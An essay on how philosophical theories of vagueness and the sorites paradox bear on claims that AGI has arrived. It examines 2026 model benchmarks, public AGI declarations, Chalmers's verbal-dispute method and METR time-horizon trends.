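# Theories of Vagueness and the Thresholds of AGI and Catastrophe

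## What makes "AGI" and "catastrophe" vague, and the four main accounts of vagueness

Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases and no evident sharp boundary. "Tall", "bald" and "heap" are the standard examples. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "catastrophe" are also vague, and how we apply them matters more, because people bet on when AGI will arrive and lawmakers draft duties that depend on whether a harm counts as catastrophic. Philosophers disagree about how vague words work, and therefore about what to say of borderline cases.

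Claude Fable 5.2, which the American AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, may be such a case, because it does some human work superbly and other work badly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, considers whether it is an AGI after trying it on a range of hard jobs. On a single request, it turned a tiny USB keyboard into a console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. It also rebuilt, as a website, a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, a job Mollick thinks would have taken people months. But the first version of the course was accurate and joyless, the next was a children's game, and the model noticed neither fault until he complained.

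Test results are just as uneven. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions from many disciplines, and 89.3% on a test of operating a computer. The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, on which human evaluators rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for employees.

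Mollick himself calls the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". The two labels do not quite agree, since something that is almost AGI is not AGI, while a jagged AGI sounds like a kind of AGI. Competent speakers often hedge like this when a word only partly applies. Others did not hedge. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had said in September that AGI was here.

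Loosely, an artificial general intelligence is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, about as well as people who are good at it. Mollick uses a narrower definition, which sets the standard at expert performance and counts only what a person can do at a computer. A catastrophe is an event that does harm on a very large scale. Neither of these loose definitions contains a number, and the words "most", "good" and "very large" are themselves vague.

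### Borderline cases, tolerance and precisification

A borderline case is one where a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when everyone knows the relevant facts. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him to the millimetre will not help. Fable 5.2 looks like a borderline case of "AGI" on the loose definition above, and a flood that kills sixty people and ruins one town looks like a borderline case of "catastrophe". The edge of the borderline zone is usually unclear too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. For example, twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can point to the moment when it begins.

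Vague words also seem to satisfy tolerance, the principle that a small enough change never affects whether a word applies. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, and a child does not stop being a child overnight. By the same principle, a tenth of a percentage point on the Remote Labor Index could not turn a system that is not an AGI into one that is, and one death more or fewer could not change whether a flood was a catastrophe. Each of these claims is hard to deny on its own, but a sorites argument applies tolerance repeatedly to get from a clear case to an absurd conclusion.

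People who need an exact line can draw one with a precisification, which is a way of making a vague word exact. For example, "obese" becomes "having a body mass index above 30", and "child" becomes "person under eighteen". Someone might make "AGI" exact as "system that scores at least 50% on the Remote Labor Index", and "catastrophe" as "event that kills at least 10,000 people within a year".

A precisification is admissible if it respects the word's clear cases and its logical connections to other words. "Person under sixty" is not an admissible way to sharpen "child", because people of fifty are clearly not children. "System that beats the world chess champion" is likewise inadmissible for "AGI", because a dedicated chess program can do that and is clearly not an AGI. Every catastrophe is a disaster, and to respect that logical connection, a way of sharpening both words must not set a higher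 threshold for "disaster" than for "catastrophe".

Many different lines usually meet both requirements, and the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't make any one of them correct. People choose among them on other grounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* lists simplicity, fruitfulness and closeness to past usage.

### Ambiguity, generality and plain ignorance

Not every unclear word is vague, and the remedy depends on what has gone wrong.

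An ambiguous word has two or more meanings. "AGI" on an American tax return stands for adjusted gross income, and "catastrophe" is also a name for the closing turn of a Greek tragedy. A speaker can resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended, but this does not remove vagueness. "Child", for example, can mean either someone's offspring, of any age, or a young person. If she says she meant a young person, a borderline youth is still borderline, and she cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, a company that announces that by "AGI" it means any system above 40% on the Remote Labor Index is proposing a precisification, a more exact meaning than the word already had, and other people may decline it.

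Vagueness and ambiguity also differ in how a speaker should respond to discovering them. Suppose a port inspector has called a ferry seaworthy and then learns that it is a borderline case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she must withdraw the claim, because she no longer knows it to be true. If she had learned only that a word in her report has an extra meaning in another trade, she could have let the report stand.

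A general word covers many different things under one meaning, and it can do so without being vague. "Prime number" applies to infinitely many numbers, yet every whole number either is prime or is not. "Earthquake of magnitude 5 or more" covers both harmless tremors under the sea floor and earthquakes that ruin cities, but a magnitude reading is enough to determine whether an earthquake qualifies. We can test whether a general word is also vague by checking whether any case near its boundary cannot be clearly classified. If there is no such case, the word is broad and precise.

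Narrowing a definition therefore doesn't necessarily make it less vague. "Tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman" is more specific than "tall" but still has borderline cases. Mollick's definition of AGI excludes much human work, including anything physical and anything that involves dealing with other people. This makes the question more manageable, but he still has to judge whether the model matches "most" experts at "most" tasks.

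Plain ignorance is the easiest of the three to mistake for vagueness, because in both cases people do not know what to say. The test is whether the question would remain open if all the ordinary facts were known. In the encyclopedia's example, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if that leaves doubt, consult a chart of weight for height. As long as some further method would give the answer, the problem lies with her methods. The boy is a borderline case in the sense that matters for vagueness only if no possible inquiry would settle the question, which suggests that the problem lies with the word "obese" itself.

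Another of Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 involves both problems. He told the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and designed a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before they go out to bid. He stopped the trial before finding out whether the model could run the business. This is a case of ignorance, because a longer trial would have shown whether it could. He also suspects that a few hours of human help each week would make the business worth a real attempt. If he gave that help and the business did well, no further observation would settle whether the AI had run it "independently".

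The test requires care because a question can look unanswerable when it is only unfamiliar. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question sounds like one about vagueness. The right experiment may likewise narrow a dispute over whether a model is an AGI, so it is worth looking for one before attributing the dispute to the vagueness of the word.

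The test also concerns ordinary facts, such as scores and body counts. Some philosophers believe there is a further fact, the exact location of a vague word's cutoff, and that no inquiry could reveal it. Their view is one of the four accounts below.

### How much, and of what

A word can be vague about how much of something is enough, or about which things count in the first place. "Bald" is vague in the first way, since everyone agrees that hair is what matters but nobody can say how little of it makes a man bald. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second kind with the question of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. The answer depends on whether "decapitate" means to remove a head or to leave the victim headless, not on any quantity. Past usage left this unsettled because ordinary victims have one head, so both meanings apply to them.

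"Catastrophe" is vague mostly about how much harm is required. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's hospitals and 300 people die. Two officials may accept that count, agree that deaths are what matter, and still not know whether to call the attack catastrophic. The word is also somewhat vague about which kinds of loss count, as when an accident kills nobody but destroys a fishery or a nation's savings. This comes up less than one might expect, because a large enough loss of life makes an event a catastrophe whatever else it destroys, so counting deaths is enough for the events people fear most.

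"AGI" cannot be measured on a single scale, because "general" requires breadth, and no amount of skill at one thing provides that. A definition therefore has to specify which abilities count, including whether an AGI must be able to repair a boiler or calm a frightened patient. Mollick's definition excludes such work, and Fable 5.2 is further from meeting a definition that includes it. Anthropic's page reports that the model scored 64.9% on a robotics test, but the test takes place in simulation, which is quite different from repairing a real boiler. A definition also has to specify how many of the abilities an AGI needs and how good it must be at each. "AGI" is vague about both which abilities count and how much of them is required, and settling one question does not settle the other.

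When a term depends on several dimensions, cases can also be hard to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation so that neither is redder than the other. AI models differ in the same way. In Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on scientific research (68.1% to 64.8%) but lower on business workflows (41.4% to 53.9%). Which model is nearer to being an AGI depends on how much weight each kind of work deserves, and the meaning of "AGI" doesn't specify the weights.

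AI performance on office work is similarly uneven. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models of the previous generation met 65% of the requirements for real staff tasks, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgment. An average like 65% is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't show how someone decided to weight its components.

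### Four accounts and one borderline statement

The four main accounts of vagueness are easiest to compare on a simplified case, in which whether a system is an AGI depends only on its score on the Remote Labor Index. In this case, systems below 30% clearly are not AGIs, systems above 80% clearly are, and any cutoff from 30% to 80% is admissible. These limits are invented for the example. Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 41.3%, is then a borderline case, and the question for each account is whether the statement "Claude Fable 5.2 is an AGI" is true.

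Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975, holds that speakers have never settled on one exact meaning for a vague word. A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification, meaning every acceptable way of making the word exact, and superfalse if it is false on every one. Supervaluationists equate truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity. "Fable 5.2 is an AGI" is true on an admissible precisification that sets the cutoff at 35% and false on one that sets it at 60%, so they count it as neither true nor false.

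Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp cutoffs, but we cannot know where they are. James Cargile defended it in 1969, and Timothy Williamson's 1994 book is its best-known defense. On this view, one exact score separates the systems that are AGIs from those that are not. It might be 38.6% or 71.2%. The statement about Fable 5.2 is either true or false, and nobody can find out which.

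Degree theories, which go back to Joseph Goguen's work of 1969, replace the choice between true and false with a scale from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true), and borderline statements fall in between. If the degree of truth rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 30% to 1 at a score of 80%, the statement about Fable 5.2 is true to degree (41.3 − 30) / (80 − 30), or about 0.23. A different curve would give a different degree.

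Contextualism, which Hans Kamp introduced in 1981, is the view that the boundary of a vague word depends on the context of use. Context can include the things being compared, the speakers' purposes and interests, and the standards they apply, as Hyde and Raffman (2018) explain in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*. Among people comparing Fable 5.2 with the software of 2020, the boundary may be near 35%, which would make the statement true. The same words would be false for a manager deciding whether to hand over a department's work with nobody checking it, if the boundary there is near 75%, as it may be. Without that context, a contextualist will want to know who is speaking, and for what purpose, before judging whether the statement is true.

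## Finding out what a dispute over "AGI has arrived" is about

The four accounts differ over borderline cases, but a dispute about whether AGI has arrived may not involve one. If people disagree about what a system can do, somebody should test it. Testing won't help if they agree about what it can do but mean different things by "AGI". Most real disputes combine these kinds of disagreement, so anyone who has to judge one should first separate them.

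### Barring the word

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a method for finding out what a dispute is about in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, keeping the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round it means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

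Asking for definitions doesn't always work, because people can use a word well without being able to define it. Chalmers's alternative, the method of elimination, is to ban the word. The parties then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than language. If they can't, it was probably verbal. People who disagree over whether a defendant is a murderer can usually drop "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. But two people who agree about Pluto's size and orbit may struggle to say what they disagree about without the word "planet".

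Chalmers also gives a rough test of whether the new disagreement is part of the old one. It passes if reasonable parties who came to agree that the replacement sentence is true would then agree that the original is true, and if they would likewise agree that the original is false once they agreed that the replacement is false. He excludes disagreements that bear on the original only through the disputed word, such as whether scientists should define "planet" in whatever way is most useful to them.

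The method can fail when a language has too few words. If "good" were a language's only moral word, people who were banned from using it could not state a real moral disagreement. This is unlikely to happen with "AGI", since English has plenty of other words for tasks, mistakes and supervision.

A more important limit here is that banning the word separates disagreements about ordinary facts from all others, but doesn't separate disagreements about meaning from borderline cases. Chalmers imagines two epistemicists who agree on a man's exact height but dispute whether he is tall. By their own theory one of them is right, because "tall" has a sharp cutoff. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal in a broad sense, since they agree on everything else about the man. To tell a disagreement about meaning from a borderline case, the judge has to give the parties a single definition. If they then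 agree, they had meant different things before. If they accept the definition, agree on the facts and still differ or hesitate, the case is borderline. This test doesn't require choosing among the four accounts of vagueness.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that people have their own definitions. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by The New Stack in which Brockman says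 it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

Those remarks are hedged, but some of the coverage was less so. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, presents them as a plain claim. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote plainly on X that AGI had arrived. Others denied it, and their denials were of quite different kinds.

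If we remove the word "AGI", much of Brockman's case is about how well Astra uses a computer. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he singled out Astra's ability to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than a person could. He also pointed to its score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with extra software connecting it to the test.

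The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees with much of this. He finds the model impressive and thinks it is probably a genuine advance, but he calls its robustness the key question and expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". That prediction does not contain the word "AGI", and people can test it by giving Astra such tasks, so this part of the dispute is about facts.

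It is unclear whether Astra's reliability at open-ended work is part of the dispute in Chalmers's sense. Marcus would probably drop much of his objection if Astra proved reliable, but Brockman might not withdraw his remarks if it proved unreliable, because he never said how reliable an AGI has to be. The tests are still worth running, even though a bad result might not settle the disagreement.

Marcus has also made his standard more concrete. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bet about ten tasks, and on the day of Astra's launch Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as spelling out what a well-educated adult can do. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough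 for an Oscar. Very few well-educated adults could write that screenplay. Someone could therefore agree that an AGI must match a well-educated adult and that Astra cannot write the screenplay, and still think that Astra qualifies.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made what looks like a purely factual objection. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but his prediction fails Chalmers's test, because Brockman could concede every example Walsh found without giving up his claim. Walsh was asking whether Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and one such failure is enough to show that it hasn't. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a few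 such failures may not matter on that definition. Here the two men disagree about whether AGI has to match all human cognitive abilities or outperform humans at most paid work.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI had "absolutely" not been achieved, and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an earlier model, so this is weak evidence about Astra, but it is a good example because nobody disputes what happened. A system that needs three hours of supervision for this job is clearly not "highly autonomous". If Halperin had instead stepped in twice, for five minutes each time, it could have been a borderline case, much like Mollick's business if he had given the AI a few hours of help each week.

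Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to withhold any verdict, including the verdict that Astra is not an AGI.

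Huang's claim is the hardest to restate. On a podcast in March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but according to Roytburg, his September post didn't mention that standard. If he still held to it, he was making a factual claim without enough evidence. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told her that the idea remains hypothetical until somebody sees one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, build such a business. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, because Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. That is a reason to discount Huang's word as evidence of what Astra can do, but it doesn't show that his claim is false.

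Banning the word "AGI" can dissolve apparent agreements as well as disputes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also thinks that AGI is here. But according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he believes it arrived with language models, because language let people ask them for an open-ended range of things. So he, Brockman and Huang could all say "AGI has arrived" while disagreeing about what arrived and when. A survey that counted all three as holding the same view would be misleading.

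Sometimes the two sides have to ban more than one word. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that an AGI might have to learn continuously, whereas current models write notes and consult them later. Brockman replied that whether a system keeps its memories in a scratchpad or in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is a detail. Neither man disputed what the models do. If they went on to argue about whether taking notes is really "learning", they would need to ban that word too. They could then ask whether a model that is corrected for a mistake on Monday will repeat it on Friday.

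### When the word itself matters

Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. A court may have to settle what counts as murder, or the parties to a contract what counts as performance. Words like "torture" also carry attitudes, so it matters which acts a community applies them to. "AGI" used to have legal force through OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. By September, according to the report that Siegler quotes, Brockman was describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

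The term "AGI" still carries expectations. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd argued early in 2026 that people should not apply it to the models of the time, partly because doing so makes AGI sound tame. People will ask why so little has changed if these models are AGI. Todd expects much wilder changes from systems that can do almost everything humans can, and he wants people to be warned. This is a respectable argument about how to use a word, but it isn't evidence about any model. Someone who accepts Todd's account of what the models can do could still reject his argument about the word.

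### Arguing from clear cases

Seven months before Astra appeared, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Their argument doesn't rely on a cutoff. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They don't see this as a problem, because people can recognise clear, or paradigm, cases without an exact boundary. Human beings clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however well it calculates.

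They then compare language models with the human paradigm. According to Erika Johnson's account of the article for the university, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They sort the evidence into levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest is adequate conversation of the kind Alan Turing proposed as a test. Other researchers at the same university had found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next level includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. Above that are revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any humans make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models meet the lower two levels. They conclude that we should credit the models with general intelligence, since we credit other people with it on weaker evidence.

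Part of this reasoning is sound whichever theory of vagueness is correct. If a man of 1.95 metres is clearly tall, so is a man of 2 metres, wherever the boundary lies. In general, if a word clearly applies to one thing, it also applies to anything that ranks at least as high in every respect relevant to the word.

The phrase "every respect that counts" is the difficulty, because the models of early 2026 were better than people in some respects and worse in others. Todd judged them worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, at navigating visually and at dealing with people trying to cheat them. Some of these weaknesses have shrunk since, but the comparison with humans is decisive only if the remaining ones don't count.

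That is presumably why Chen and colleagues argue at length that general intelligence doesn't require various things that humans have. They say it doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. It also doesn't require setting one's own goals, since an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. And it doesn't require quick learning, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who reached it in a year.

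The paradigm does not support these points, though they may all be good ones. Humans have bodies, goals and quick learning along with general intelligence, so agreeing that humans are a clear case does not show which of these the term requires. Two people can accept both paradigms, the human and the calculator, and still classify a language model differently. Clear cases limit the acceptable ways of making a word exact, but they settle a further case only if it matches or beats a clear case in every respect that anyone could reasonably count, or falls short of a clear non-case in every such respect.

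Two readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, objected that the article's argument seems to shift. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines AGI as a system able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then treats the demand for a body as anthropocentric, even though its own definition measures AGI against humans. Will Conner thought the examples of disembodied minds show at most that such minds could be intelligent, not that they could be generally intelligent. In Chalmers's terms, both suspect that one word is being used with two meanings. Chalmers's remedy, the subscript gambit, replaces the word with numbered terms. AGI₁ could be a system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks, including those that involve controlling a body, and AGI₂ a system that can do almost all the tasks that don't. The models of early 2026 were clearly not AGI₁. Whether they were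 AGI₂ is a better question, and it is partly factual.

### Whether it matters how the system works

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a more basic objection in a comment on the same page. He imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. With a large enough table, a machine could handle any task that involves only typing, but it would just be looking things up, and nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that intelligence cannot consist in giving good answers.

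No one could build such a table, because a keyboard with 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ different messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that his point is about the concept of intelligence, so the example needs only to be possible in principle. He seems right, but the impossibility matters when applying the example to language models. They are far too small to store a reply to every message, so they must do something other than look replies up. The example shows that intelligence can't be defined by answers alone, but it leaves open whether a language model is intelligent.

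Chen and colleagues can accept this, because they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Maudlin's other argument is therefore a bigger threat to their view. When a person answers well, we also know that the answer came from a human brain, which supports our conclusion that the person is intelligent. We lack that support with a machine. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that the fruit in a grocer's shop is real, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making convincing imitations. So it isn't biased to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person.

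Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar argument with experimental evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In a 1964 study, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. According to the paper, this does not show flexible reasoning outside the task. The paper also describes an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but where the evidence was thin, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident.

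That last finding gives the dispute some factual content even without the words "intelligence" and "AGI". If two systems agree on easy cases but reach their answers differently, they may give different answers on hard ones. The question is then how well a model's performance carries over to situations unlike its tests. Marcus asked the same question about Astra, and an employer or a regulator can investigate it directly.

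Suppose, however, that a model's performance did carry over well, and that Maudlin still refused to call the model intelligent because it worked in the wrong way. His opponents could grant that it worked differently, since they hold that intelligence need not follow the human pattern. Unless the two sides expected different things of the model, the rest of their argument would be about the word "intelligent". Quattrociocchi and colleagues also raise a verbal issue when they complain that recent claims redefine AGI. It is worth asking whether someone has moved the standard, but nobody can learn from the answer what a model can do.

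### Why the fuzziness used to be harmless

People used the word "AGI" for two decades without much need for any of this. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains why by describing AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when every AI system did one narrow job such as filtering spam, all of these ideas lay in roughly the same direction, and the word was good enough to indicate it. Today's systems are inside the cloud, where they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the word no longer indicates a particular direction.

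The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the situation to driving to the Bay Area. A driver in Nebraska only needs to know the name of the region, but once she arrives, she needs to know whether she is going to Oakland or San Jose.

Toner adds that the differences between definitions might never have mattered if AI had improved evenly. A system that advanced from schoolchild to professor level in every subject at once would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Real systems improve unevenly, so they may meet one definition years before they meet another.

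She recommends that people name the development they have in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that doesn't need humans to supply its energy and chips. This is a good way to apply Chalmers's ban in advance. Some vagueness remains, since people could still dispute whether research is "fully" automated at a laboratory where humans choose the goals, but they would know which borderline case they were arguing about.

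### A procedure

Someone who has to judge a claim that AGI has arrived can proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim in the speaker's own words, with its hedges, and note which system it is about. Headlines are not reliable for this.
2. Ask each side to restate its position without "AGI" or close substitutes such as "general intelligence" and "human-level". Ban any further word that starts to cause the same trouble.
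3. For each disagreement that remains, ask whether settling it would change either side's verdict. If it would, look for a test or a record that could settle it.
4. If no such disagreement remains, number the definitions in play and ask for a verdict on each one. If the sides now agree, they were disagreeing about meaning. They can stop there, unless a law, a contract or a bet uses the word, in which case the question is what it means in that document.
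5. If both sides accept one definition and the same facts, and still differ or cannot decide, treat the case as borderline. More testing of the same system won't help, and the answer will depend on how one thinks vague words work.

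## Whether gradual progress rules out a date for AGI's arrival

Whether AGI has arrived may be a borderline question simply because progress is gradual. Each model is somewhat better than the last, and no single improvement looks large enough to turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is. It doesn't follow that AGI will never arrive or that talk of its arrival is meaningless, although the argument that it will never arrive is surprisingly hard to fault.

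### The argument in both directions

The argument is a version of the sorites paradox, which *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* (Dinis, 2017) traces to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BCE. The AI version runs as follows.

1. An early system, such as a language model of 2019, is not an AGI.
2. If a system is not an AGI, then a system that is only very slightly better is not an AGI either.
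3. So no later system is an AGI, however good it is.

The second premise is the principle of tolerance. The reverse argument uses it too, but starts at the other end.

1. A system that does all intellectual work as well as the best human professionals, without help, is an AGI.
2. If a system is an AGI, then a system that is only very slightly worse is an AGI too.
3. So a pocket calculator is an AGI.

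People use both arguments in ordinary disputes. A sceptic argues forwards when dismissing each new model as the previous one with better scores, and an enthusiast argues in reverse when saying "if you would call next year's model an AGI, you can't refuse the word to this one". The premises of the two arguments look equally plausible, but the conclusions cannot both be true, so anyone who relies on one argument has to explain what is wrong with the other.

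One can accept the forward conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Unger once held that, strictly speaking, vague terms such as "child" cannot apply to anything. On that view AGI will never arrive, but only in the sense that there are no children either, so the conclusion gives no reason to worry less about what the machines will do.

### A series with real numbers

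METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, publishes figures that can fill in the steps. Its main measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended.

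The leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Doubling in that time, roughly 110 days, means growing by about 0.6% a day, which adds about ten minutes a day to a 27-hour horizon.

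Suppose for simplicity that whether a system is an AGI depends only on its time horizon, and that systems below 10 hours clearly are not AGIs, systems above 1,000 hours (about half a working year) clearly are, and everything in between is borderline. These limits are invented, like those in the earlier example based on the Remote Labor Index. At the current rate, the trend takes about three years to go from 1 hour to 1,000, and the last 728 days of that are in the borderline zone. The forward argument therefore needs about 1,090 one-day steps. The reverse argument needs about 2,400 one-day steps to get from 1,000 hours down to one second, a generous estimate of a calculator's horizon.

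A day's growth adds ten minutes to a 27-hour horizon, which slightly raises the chance of success on many tasks. Nobody using the system on Tuesday would notice that it had been a little weaker on Monday, and nobody could measure the change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months' growth at the current rate.

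This is a practical limit on dating anything by time horizon, even with an exact cutoff, but it doesn't establish the second premise. An improvement too small to detect could still carry a system across the cutoff, as a millimetre can take someone over a height limit. The premise gets its support from the further thought that nothing in the meaning of "AGI" would make ten minutes matter. If a contract set the cutoff at 100 hours, ten minutes could matter a great deal.

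Equal percentage gains in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The sorites argument still works, because its steps have to be small but need not be equal. Anyone who thinks a day is too long a step can use hours instead.

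### Which step fails

Nearly everyone who thinks about the argument wants to reject the second premise. It seems plausible for neighbouring systems, but if it has no exceptions, it also implies that a thousand-hour system isn't an AGI unless a one-hour system is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the logician George Boolos with pointing this out for "child", where the premise implies that anyone who is a child at one day old is still a child at 36,500 days. It suggests that people may overlook such consequences because they hear the premise as a loose generalisation, like "people have ten toes", which allows occasional exceptions. "Small improvements don't turn a system into an AGI" is sensible as a generalisation of that kind, but the argument needs it to hold at every one of a thousand steps.

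If it's false that every slight improvement leaves a non-AGI a non-AGI, then in standard logic some slight improvement turns a non-AGI into an AGI. Rejecting the premise therefore seems to imply a sharp cutoff, which most people wanted to avoid. The four accounts of vagueness differ over how to handle this problem, and so over how to treat a claim such as "AGI arrived on 4 May 2027". If the trend continued smoothly from 27 hours on 20 November 2026, the horizon would rise from about 76.2 hours to about 76.7 on 4 May.

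Epistemicists accept the cutoff. They hold that the second premise is false because it fails at exactly one step, and that AGI arrives on the day that step falls. The claim about 4 May is true if the cutoff is at 76.5 hours and false if it is anywhere outside that half-hour. On Timothy Williamson's account, nobody could find out which, because knowledge requires a margin for error. An epistemicist who thought every day in the borderline zone equally likely would give 4 May a probability of 1 in 728.

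Supervaluationists also reject the second premise, because it fails at some step on every admissible way of making "AGI" exact (every "precisification"). But that step differs between precisifications, so the premise doesn't definitely fail at any particular step. "AGI arrived on 4 May 2027" is true if the cutoff is 76.5 hours and false if it is 200, so it is neither true nor false, although "some day was the first" is true on every precisification. A claim about a longer period can also be true on every precisification. On this trend the horizon enters the borderline zone in June 2026 and leaves it in June 2028, so a supervaluationist can say outright that AGI arrives between those dates.

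For a degree theorist, each step in the zone is very nearly true, and the small shortfalls add up until the conclusion is wholly false. If the degree of truth rises evenly over the 728 days, "the leading system is an AGI" gains about 0.0014 a day and reaches 0.44 on 4 May 2027. To claim that AGI arrived on that day is to say that the leading system was an AGI on 4 May and was not one on 3 May. Under the usual rule, a statement joined by "and" is only as true as its less true part, so this claim is also true to degree 0.44. The same claim about 5 May has the same degree of truth, to two decimal places, although AGI can't have first arrived on both days. A degree theorist would do better to report how far the change had gone than to ask which day AGI arrived.

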